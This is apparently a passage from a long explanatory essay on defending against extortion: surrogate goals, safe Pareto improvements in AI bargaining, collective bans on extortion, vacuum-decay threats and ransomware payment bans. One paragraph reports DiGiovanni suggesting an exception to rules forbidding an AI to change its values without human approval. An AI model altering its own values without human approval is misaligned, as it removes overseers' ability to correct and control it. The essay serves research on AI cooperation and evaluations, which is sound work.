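Baumann had AI systems in mind, because people can't easily change their goals on purpose. But he suggests that outrage at the burning of flags or holy books could be a human example, though probably an unplanned one, since it lets enemies attack a symbol instead of the country or religion itself.

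### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked when people who leave their bargaining to representatives can be sure of such an improvement without predicting how the representatives will bargain.

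In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it, and by default both will raise armies, because a country without one risks invasion. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only their leaders, not armies, but to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one.

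| What the commissions choose | Worth to each country with armies | Worth to each country with leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −5 and −5 | 1 and 1 |
| One demands it and the other yields | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The commissions face the same incentives under either set of instructions, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same choices. Neither country needs to know what those choices will be. In one equilibrium of this game, each commission demands the desert one time in six, so under the original instructions war would come one time in 36. In that case, the new instructions raise each country's average result from 0.83 to 1.

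These improvements do not help a country that always yields. If Aliceland's commission is reckless and Bobbesia's is cautious, Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0 with or without armies. The improvement is safe for both countries because it does not change their bargaining power, but that also means it preserves any advantage a country gets from being callous.

### When each side would choose it

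Agents might still refuse such an arrangement for fear of weakening their own position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem with players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In one game, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both users get nothing.

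If each assistant expects the other to give way, both insist on their favourite slot and the meeting fails. DiGiovanni and his co-authors add a renegotiation step. Each program makes its usual demand, but if the demands clash and both programs accept the same better outcome, they switch to it. Here they could both switch to the third slot.

The main result is that each player expects to do at least as well by offering to renegotiate as by not offering, provided the offer goes only as far as the point where nobody gets less than they would in the efficient outcome they like least. An outcome is efficient if no other would help one player without hurting another. In the scheduling game, this guarantees each user a payoff of 1. Offering only this much gives the other side no reason to bargain harder, because the fallback is never better for them than getting everything they demanded. The proof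 assumes that players submit their programs at the same time and that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate.

For Alice and Bob, the efficient outcomes are that he pays, or that he refuses and she does nothing. The least Alice has in either outcome is $10,000, and the least Bob has is $9,000. If he refuses and she is committed to pressing the button, they could settle for those amounts by having Bob destroy $1,000 of his own money and Alice leave the button alone. Alice would be $500 better off than if she had pressed it, and Bob would be $9,000 better off, though no better off than if he had paid.

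A serious drawback of this fallback is that Alice loses nothing by threatening Bob, even if he refuses. Without the fallback, Bob could give in to a demand for $1,000 up to a third of the time without making threats profitable. With it, any chance that he will pay makes them profitable. Reducing the losses from conflict may lead to more of it, as insurance can make people careless.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* calls this moral hazard and considers two conditions that might prevent it. Under participation independence, Alice demands what she would have demanded if Bob had not joined the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, she demands what she would have demanded if she had known beforehand that he wouldn't join. An agent can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but only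 because it expected the other side to take part. Without that expectation, it would have demanded 50%. Which condition agents would insist on is an open question.

Another solution is to keep conflict just as bad for both sides but give what they lose to a third party. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a version of Chicken in which a crash leaves the two drivers with 24 fewer points between them than any other outcome. The drivers agree never to crash and to pay an outsider those 24 points whenever their choices would have led to a crash, so daring is as risky for each of them as before. They sell the right to this payment in advance. If each would dare one time in six, the right is worth two thirds of a point, which they share.

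### Why a threatener might not cooperate

Surrogate goals only work if the threatener prefers to threaten the substitute. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann observes that each side may know things the other doesn't. Suppose only Alice knows that the button actually costs her $300. She will then ignore the $490 sphere and threaten the button. Bob could protect himself by choosing a surrogate that costs her only $250, but this makes her threats cheaper, so the rate at which he can safely give in to a demand for $1,000 falls from 33% to 20%.

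Others also have to believe that Bob cares about his surrogate goal. People judge what others care about by what they do, and a good surrogate goal hardly affects behaviour. A dread of platinum spheres wouldn't show in Bob's daily life the way a fear of death shows when someone looks both ways before crossing the road. Bob could spend money campaigning against spheres to prove he is sincere, but that money would be wasted. Baumann hopes that AI systems could avoid this problem if their makers built them with goals that everyone can inspect.

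Some threateners also want the real harm. Terrorists who kill a hostage for publicity would get none from making a sphere, and a cowbird that destroys a warbler's nest gains a new place to lay its eggs. If Alice has bet $600 that she will press her button, she would make the sphere instead only if it earned her as much. Surrogate goals therefore work best against threats contrived in Elhauge's sense, which are also the threats that refusal policies are meant to prevent.

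Oesterheld himself has questioned whether a surrogate goal beats every alternative, since the theory shows only that it beats carrying on as before. Bob does better with the sphere than without it, but he might do better still by committing never to pay. A threatener, however, might punish any change that makes its threats less profitable. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to leave threats about as attractive to the threatener as they were. He also suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying tougher measures, so that any punishment for those measures falls on the surrogate.

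Whether an agent starts caring before or after adopting a policy of refusing threats could matter a great deal, because caring agents lose most when a threatener ignores that policy. If Bob already dreads the sphere when he decides to refuse all threats, the threateners he fails to deter will make spheres.

Protecting a value this way is harder when several people share it. If Bob's relatives also fear for his life and each picks a different surrogate, Alice may do better by threatening to kill him than by threatening any one surrogate, because killing him frightens the whole family. If they all pick the same surrogate, some will have to respond to threats that used to concern only the others. Baumann thinks the surrogates would need to overlap as much as the original goals do, which is difficult for separate agents to arrange.

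Safe Pareto improvements have a similar problem, because there may be several and each side will prefer a different one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for improvements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Improvements were much more common when players could also destroy or transfer money, but transfers tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use.

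### Building it in

An agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to get rid of it. Once Bob dreads spheres, he would like to stop people from threatening him with them, perhaps by adopting a second surrogate goal. Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar idea, considered this a fatal flaw. Baumann replied that Bob could also come to value keeping his new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, since it could adopt a policy of treating spheres as if they mattered.

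Oesterheld and colleagues' experiment with language models shows how imprecise the result can be in practice. To check whether the models had started to care about burnt money in general, they wrote 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these situations by roughly 1% to 5%. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and a simple instruction with no room to reason changed them by more than 10%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

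The scenarios were also simple, because the model could only give in or refuse. A real business facing hostile adverts could run adverts of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

In an agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, DiGiovanni assumes that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements of their own accord, and concentrates on mistakes that could rule them out beforehand. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case.

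The Center plans to test whether current models make this kind of mistake. It will look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, overlook a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable, or reject one because they misunderstand the other side's incentives. The tests will start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives further guidance on what counts as a clear failure.

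DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and doesn't know how well results from today's models will apply to later ones. The Center also wants to use AI systems to study the remaining theoretical questions, but has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about them.

### Simpler protections

Bob could instead make himself a less profitable target. The table compares several ways to do this, assuming that he gives in as often as he can without making Alice's threat profitable and that she carries out the threat whenever he refuses. The last column gives his average loss if she threatens him anyway.

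| Protection | Most Alice can demand | What carrying out the threat costs her | How often Bob can give in | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $500 | 33% | $7,000 |
| Wealth that is mostly useless to her | $500 | $500 | 50% | $5,250 |
| Counter-button | $1,000 | $2,500 | 71% | $3,857 |
| Hardening | $1,000 | $5,000 | 83% | $2,500 |
| Surrogate goal | $1,000 | $490 | 33% | $329 |

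Hardening means making a valued thing more difficult to harm, for instance by guarding a forest or storing its seeds elsewhere. In the table, it raises the cost of attacking Bob's money to $5,000. Bob still loses as much if the attack succeeds, but a threat is worth making for Alice only if he gives in far more often. Hardening suits things that exist in a few known places, and does little for someone who cares about suffering wherever it occurs.

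Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, so Bob's threat to press his counter-button may be more credible than Alice's threat. But other people may not be able to tell whether Bob's button is for defense or extortion, and if both sides press their buttons, they do more damage than if only Alice presses hers.

Baumann's example of a resource useless to others is a doctorate. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, and Alice had a button that would annul it and erase his memory of it, she could hurt him badly but he would have no money to give her, though she could still demand work from him. Most people would struggle to hold all their wealth in forms useless to others. Money is useful because it can buy other things, including protection for animals, and an agent that gave it up to avoid extortion might fall behind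 rivals who kept it.

Finally, Bob could split into several agents, which is impossible for a person but might be possible for an organization or an AI system. Suppose ten agents hold $1,000 each, and Alice's button can destroy any one agent's money. She can get at most $1,000 from each target, and if all ten retaliate whenever she attacks one, she risks as much as if she had attacked a single rich target. If they don't, she can extort them one at a time without that risk. Baumann isn't confident that splitting up helps, and thinks joining together might work better.

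## Collective enforcement of bans on extortion

Besides defending one another, potential targets who join together can forbid extortion and punish anyone who tries it. Baumann points out in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that modern societies already make extortion a crime, and thinks the ban works reasonably well because most people dislike risk. If future agents did the same, someone who cared about animals or rainforests might keep their resources without having to refuse or redirect threats.

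### Why agents might agree to a ban

Extortion makes people worse off on average, because threateners sometimes carry out their threats. Baumann argues in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that agents who are unsure whether they will be threateners or targets therefore have a common interest in making threats harder. If Bob gives in to a demand for $1,000 60% of the time, and Alice presses her button whenever he refuses, she gains $400 on average and he loses $4,600. Someone who might end up in either position would want to ban such threats unless they were more than 92% sure of being Alice.

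The argument is weaker if threats nearly always succeed. If Bob always paid, the $1,000 would just pass from him to Alice, and anyone who expected to be in Alice's position more often than in Bob's would oppose a ban.

Baumann accepts that agents may not agree to a ban on extortion once they are confident that they will only make threats and never receive them. Someone who doesn't care about animals knows that nobody will extort them by threatening animals, so they would gain nothing from a ban on only those threats. They might still support a ban on all extortion, because others can threaten their property or their life. People with unusual concerns therefore have a better chance of finding allies if they campaign against extortion in general.

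Agents who know they have the advantage might also want payment for giving it up. Under the coco value, the bargaining rule that gives full weight to each side's threats, Alice's button is worth $4,750. She would sign a ban only if Bob paid her about that much, which is what she could have extorted from him. Agents can avoid this problem by agreeing to the ban before anyone knows who will own the buttons.

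Christiano argued that a majority strong enough to stop a minority doesn't have to copy it, so if 99% of agents opposed extortion, they might simply prevent the other 1% from practising it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less confident. In their Forethought essay, they say it isn't obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be acceptable to all sides, or stable. A member could, for example, sign while it was weak and leave once it had a button of its own. They expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help an agreement last but would also help extorters bind themselves to their threats. They still think people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

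To protect caring values in competition with callous ones, a group that bans extortion would have to agree on what counts as extortion, find out when it happens, and punish it without putting most of the burden on the people the ban protects.

### Agreeing on what to forbid

Courts also enforce bans on extortion by threat. A court threatens to fine extorters, and fining them costs it money. If the court's only purpose is to deter people, its threat is contrived under Elhauge's test, because it would have no reason to punish anyone if it could not threaten punishment. A ban on every contrived threat would then forbid the threats used to enforce it.

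Baumann's test is whether a practice leaves the average agent better or worse off than if it did not exist. Courts pass this test and extortion fails it. But to apply it, people must agree on whose interests count and on what they would have had without the practice, which is the baseline problem again.

The wording of a ban could also help or hurt caring people. Suppose Bob and his friends tell a farmer that they will stop buying her eggs unless she treats her hens better. She might call this extortion, especially if they like her eggs and would otherwise have kept buying them. A ban broad enough to cover boycotts would take away one of the main ways caring people influence callous producers. But if the ban were narrow, Alice could disguise a threat by buying a farm, treating the animals cruelly and offering to stop for a fee, claiming that this is simply how she farms.

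Whoever writes the rules could also use them for other purposes, and a coalition formed to stop extortion could itself become the strongest extorter. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that under majority rule, the majority could ban activities that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly.

Retaliation is another gap in such bans because, as Baumann observes, people who disapprove of extortion may not object to retaliatory threats. Two groups could then keep harming each other, each claiming that the other started it, without breaking the rule as either understands it.

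### False accusations

Extorters usually make their threats in private, so a coalition often has to rely on what the people involved report. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2019) shows how people can use such reports for extortion.

In their model, a manager meets a long series of workers, each only once. The worker decides how hard to work, the manager decides what to pay, and nobody else sees either decision. The worker can then send a message to all later workers. Say a day's good work costs the worker $100 in effort and is worth $200 to the manager. If workers only report what happened, the manager will pay $100, because a worker she cheated would tell later workers and none of them would work hard for her.

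But a worker can do nothing all day, then threaten to report the manager as a cheat unless she pays him $99. She was willing to pay $100 to avoid a bad report, so she will pay $99. He gets $99 for no effort, while an honest worker's $100 only makes up for the effort. So every worker would rather make the threat than work. The manager then expects nothing from future workers, so a bad report can't hurt her and she stops paying. Barron and Guo proved that in every equilibrium of this model, nobody works or gets paid.

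Letting the manager publish her own account doesn't help, because if a complaint of extortion reduced her punishment, she would complain every time, whether or not it was true. A worker who has left loses nothing by sending a false report, so even a slight preference for keeping his word would make him carry out the threat. A slight preference for telling the truth would restore cooperation, but honest workers earn less than extorters. Barron and Guo warn that organizations that rely on this kind of punishment may attract the people most willing to abuse it.

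They cite research on the early years of eBay, when sellers extorted good reviews by threatening to leave bad ones for any buyer who complained. A ban on extortion could have the same weakness. Alice could demand $1,000 from Bob by threatening to accuse *him* of extortion, and the harsher the punishment for extortion, the more she could ask for.

Barron and Guo found several remedies. If everyone could see how hard each worker had worked, others would ignore complaints from those who had done nothing, and the problem would disappear. Imperfect evidence helps less. Suppose an inspector finds signs of work on 90% of the days when a worker worked and 30% of the days when he didn't, and other workers punish the manager only if there is both a bad report and evidence of work. The punishment must then cost her at least $167 to make working worthwhile. At $167, a worker who has worked can demand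 90% of that cost, or $150, and one who hasn't can demand 30%, or $50. The manager therefore pays the worker $50 more than the $100 for which she could have had the work. Workers may therefore collectively prefer flawed investigations to accurate ones.

A public record of payments can also help enforce a ban on extortion. If others punish the manager unless she pays exactly $100, an idle worker can't tempt her with a demand for $99. Others can then set the punishment so that she is indifferent between paying $100 and being punished, which leaves her free to pay honest workers and refuse idle ones. But this indifference is fragile, and if the record is unreliable, they will sometimes punish her when nobody has done anything wrong.

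The remaining remedy is a lasting relationship between the manager and each worker. Each can punish the other for cheating by ending their good relations. The worker can also end them if the manager gives in to a threat he makes, which gives her a reason to refuse. If good relations are worth $40 more than bad ones to each of them, they can sustain work that costs up to $120 in effort, three times that difference. This remedy does not work against an extorter who deals with each target only once.

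### Catching extorters who have little to lose

Even if a court knows the truth about every case it hears, many cases may never reach it. The table shows how likely extorters must be to get caught for extortion to become unprofitable. It assumes that the target always pays, that the court takes everything from the extorters it catches, including the ransom, and that extorters care only about their average wealth.

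| What the extorter owns | What it demands | Chance of being caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 9% |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | 91% |
| 1% of the world | Another 49% of the world | 98% |

The last row describes Christiano's Y-agents, the 1% minority that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. Punishment has to be more certain when an extorter owns less or demands more. Courts can make up for this by punishing people in ways other than taking their money, such as prison, which most people fear so much that a modest chance of it deters them. Agents that care only about resources, such as a paperclip maximiser, would mind prison only because it interrupts their work.

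### Sharing the cost

Baumann describes preventing extortion as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. He isn't sure that it would be worth the effort for the average agent, and each agent can hope that others will do it instead. He expects the agents most vulnerable to extortion to contribute more, because they gain the most from preventing it.

Suppose an extorter takes $1,000 a year from one of ten neighbours, chosen at random, and a guard who costs $500 a year could prevent it. Each neighbour loses $100 a year on average, so nobody would hire the guard on their own. Now suppose one of them cares deeply about animals, and the extorter targets her 60% of the time. She loses $600 a year on average, so she would hire the guard on her own, which would protect the other nine for free. Without the guard, she loses about $556 a year more than each of them. With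 the guard, she still spends $500 a year more than they do.

If caring people pay for policing alone, their share of resources could shrink over time, much as it would under extortion. If a group with half of all wealth used up 1% of its holdings on policing in every period, its share would fall to about 38% after fifty periods, compared with 27% if it lost 2% each period to extorters who also used the money up. Its share would stay at 50% if everyone paid in proportion to their wealth. A fair tax therefore matters as much as an effective police force, but callous agents have less reason to vote for it.

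### A small party that can destroy everything

An extorter is hardest to police when it controls very little but could destroy everything. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, one reader noted that vacuum decay, the standard example, might give agents this power unless someone polices them everywhere. A race to launch space probes could make such policing harder to establish.

Punishment can't deter someone who is prepared to trigger the collapse, because it would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy the police along with everyone else. The members would have to prevent anyone from building the device, and a single failure would be enough. If ten million settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance of building and using one, the chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 22,000.

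Someone who wanted resources could threaten to use the device, and might not even need to have one. Suppose a majority that owns 99% of the world thinks there is a 5% chance that a small group has a working device and would use it. The majority would then expect to lose less by handing over anything under about 5% of the world than by refusing.

Physicists disagree about whether such a device is possible. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 20 experts in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. On average, the experts put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 45.6%. If it is possible, they put the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger it at 18.8%. Multiplying these gives roughly 9%, but few experts held a view close to the second average. Eleven thought there was no chance of triggering it, several because the extreme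 conditions of the early universe would already have done so. Five put the chance at 90% or more. The researchers invited 105 people, and some declined because they feared that journalists would misrepresent the results as a warning about current experiments.

A detailed analysis, *Destroying the universe*, estimates about a 25% chance of triggering vacuum decay, combining 10% through the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, and 16% through the unknown physics of quantum gravity. The Higgs route needs less than a kilojoule, roughly the food energy in a crumb of bread, but in a form that nobody knows how to create. Colliding particles to make tiny black holes might also trigger decay, but with existing methods this could take an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

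A ban is easier to enforce if decay is hard to trigger. If triggering it took engineering on the scale of a galaxy, only a few great powers could do it, and they would struggle to hide the construction. The other members could then watch those powers and leave small settlements alone. If someone found an easy method, every settlement would need an inspector. *Destroying the universe* concludes that if anyone could deliberately trigger decay, a completely hands-off approach to settling space would be unwise.

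Such close supervision has its own dangers, which Carlsmith discussed in connection with locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume. Stopping locusts from taking over might require limits on reproduction, space settlement, technology and weapons. He compared this to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because he had heard they would overthrow him. People who support central control usually imagine their favourite version of it, but they might get tyranny, incompetence or stagnation instead. Carlsmith still thought the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least against locusts.

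An ordinary ban on extortion would be less intrusive, because it forbids an act and lets people value whatever they like. But a ban that has to prevent every act of extortion in the universe would need much the same powers that worried Carlsmith.

### Bans on paying

When governments can't reach extorters, they can try to stop victims from paying. This approach suits ransomware because, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), most of the gangs that attack British targets are based in Russia, where British police can't arrest them.

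Paying an extorter harms others by encouraging extortion, and a ban on paying also addresses this harm. But the penalty has to be severe. If Bob is sure that Alice will press her button, refusing costs him $10,000 and paying costs him $1,000, so he will refuse only if the fine for paying is more than $9,000. If he cared about the threatened harm as much as losing $1,000,000, the fine would have to be more than $999,000. The people who care most are therefore the most likely to break the law and hide the payment.

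A 1991 Italian law had prosecutors freeze the assets of kidnapping victims' families so that the families could not pay ransoms. Families could still borrow from friends or hide the crime from the police, and hiding it would make the kidnappers harder to catch. Kidnapping did become rare in Italy, but it had already fallen a long way from its peak of about 75 cases in 1977. The police had also become better at catching the gangs, so the decline can't all be due to the law.

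Sicilian shopkeepers who pay the Mafia protection money, known as the *pizzo*, face a similar problem. In 1991 the Mafia murdered Libero Grassi, a Palermo clothing manufacturer who had publicly refused to pay. In 2004 a group of young people in Palermo founded Addiopizzo ("Goodbye, *pizzo*"), which publishes a list of businesses that refuse and asks customers to shop there. This rewards people for refusing instead of punishing them for paying. Extorters who target one member also attract the attention of many others. About a thousand businesses have joined, and former mafiosi have reportedly told investigators that they avoided members because demanding money from them was too much trouble. But most businesses in Palermo have not joined, and those that did may have been in less danger to begin with.

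Several governments have made similar commitments about ransomware.

| Measure | Who should not pay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina law, 2021 | State and local public bodies | Private victims can still pay |
| Florida law, 2022 | State agencies and local governments | Private victims can still pay |
| International Counter Ransomware Initiative pledge, 2023 | Bodies under national governments | It is not legally binding |
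| UK plan, December 2026 | Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure | Other businesses can still pay, and it is not yet law |

The International Counter Ransomware Initiative is a group of several dozen governments that the United States first brought together in 2021. It has publicly pledged that national governments will refuse to pay ransoms, but most ransomware victims are private.

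A ban doesn't necessarily prevent attacks on the people it covers. In 2024 a gang called RansomHub stole data from Florida's Department of Health and published it when the department did not pay. One case can't show whether Florida would have suffered more attacks without its law, but when the gang ignored the ban, it harmed patients who had no say in the policy.

### The British plan

The British government announced on 3 December 2026 that it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office described the ban as the first of its kind, although North Carolina and Florida already banned public bodies from paying. The government intends to enact the ban through its forthcoming National Security Bill, so nobody can yet measure its effects.

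The plan is weaker than the government's earlier proposals, which would have required businesses outside the ban to tell officials before paying and let the government block some payments (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Under the new plan, medium and large organizations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, but they need to disclose a payment only after making it. Payments that break sanctions are already illegal, but British authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of the cyber sanctions until 2026.

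Gangs may not know whom the ban covers. The government will tell organizations privately if it classes them as critical infrastructure, but for security reasons it won't publish a full list. A spokesperson did not respond when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay.

Suppose an attack brings in $17,000 on average, as in the rough estimate from Chainalysis's figures, and the ban stops 30% of victims from paying. If gangs can't tell which victims those are, an average attack still brings in about $12,000, and hospitals are as likely as anyone else to be attacked. If gangs could tell, they might leave hospitals alone and attack law firms and manufacturers instead. Publishing the list of organizations covered by the ban would protect them better, but it could shift some attacks to everyone else. Some experts doubt that a partial ban would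 affect whom gangs choose, because many gangs attack whoever they happen to break into.

Exemptions may cause another problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*, security minister Dan Jarvis said the ban would have exemptions for national security. Ministers may well need them in an emergency, but if gangs learn that the government permits payment when enough is at stake, they have a reason to make their attacks more dangerous.

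### Who would still be exposed

A ban does little against extorters it can't reach, such as Russian gangs today or perhaps, in the future, a distant civilisation that never joined the agreement. People who care about suffering wherever it occurs are especially exposed to these extorters, because they can cause suffering without leaving their own territory.

A similar problem arises inside the coalition. Others would notice if Alice destroyed Bob's house, but they might never find out what she did to animals, or to computer programs capable of suffering, on her own property. A ban that protected Bob would require inspections of her home, and members who didn't share his concerns would have little reason to accept inspections of their own.

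A target may also choose not to call the police. If Alice credibly threatens to hurt the animals as soon as Bob reports her, he may pay quietly, as families of kidnap victims sometimes do. The more he cares about the animals, the less likely he is to report her, so extorters could learn to choose the targets who care most.

Even perfect enforcement would leave some of Bob's disadvantage in place, because cruelty that saves a farmer money isn't extortion, and Bob would still have to pay to stop it.
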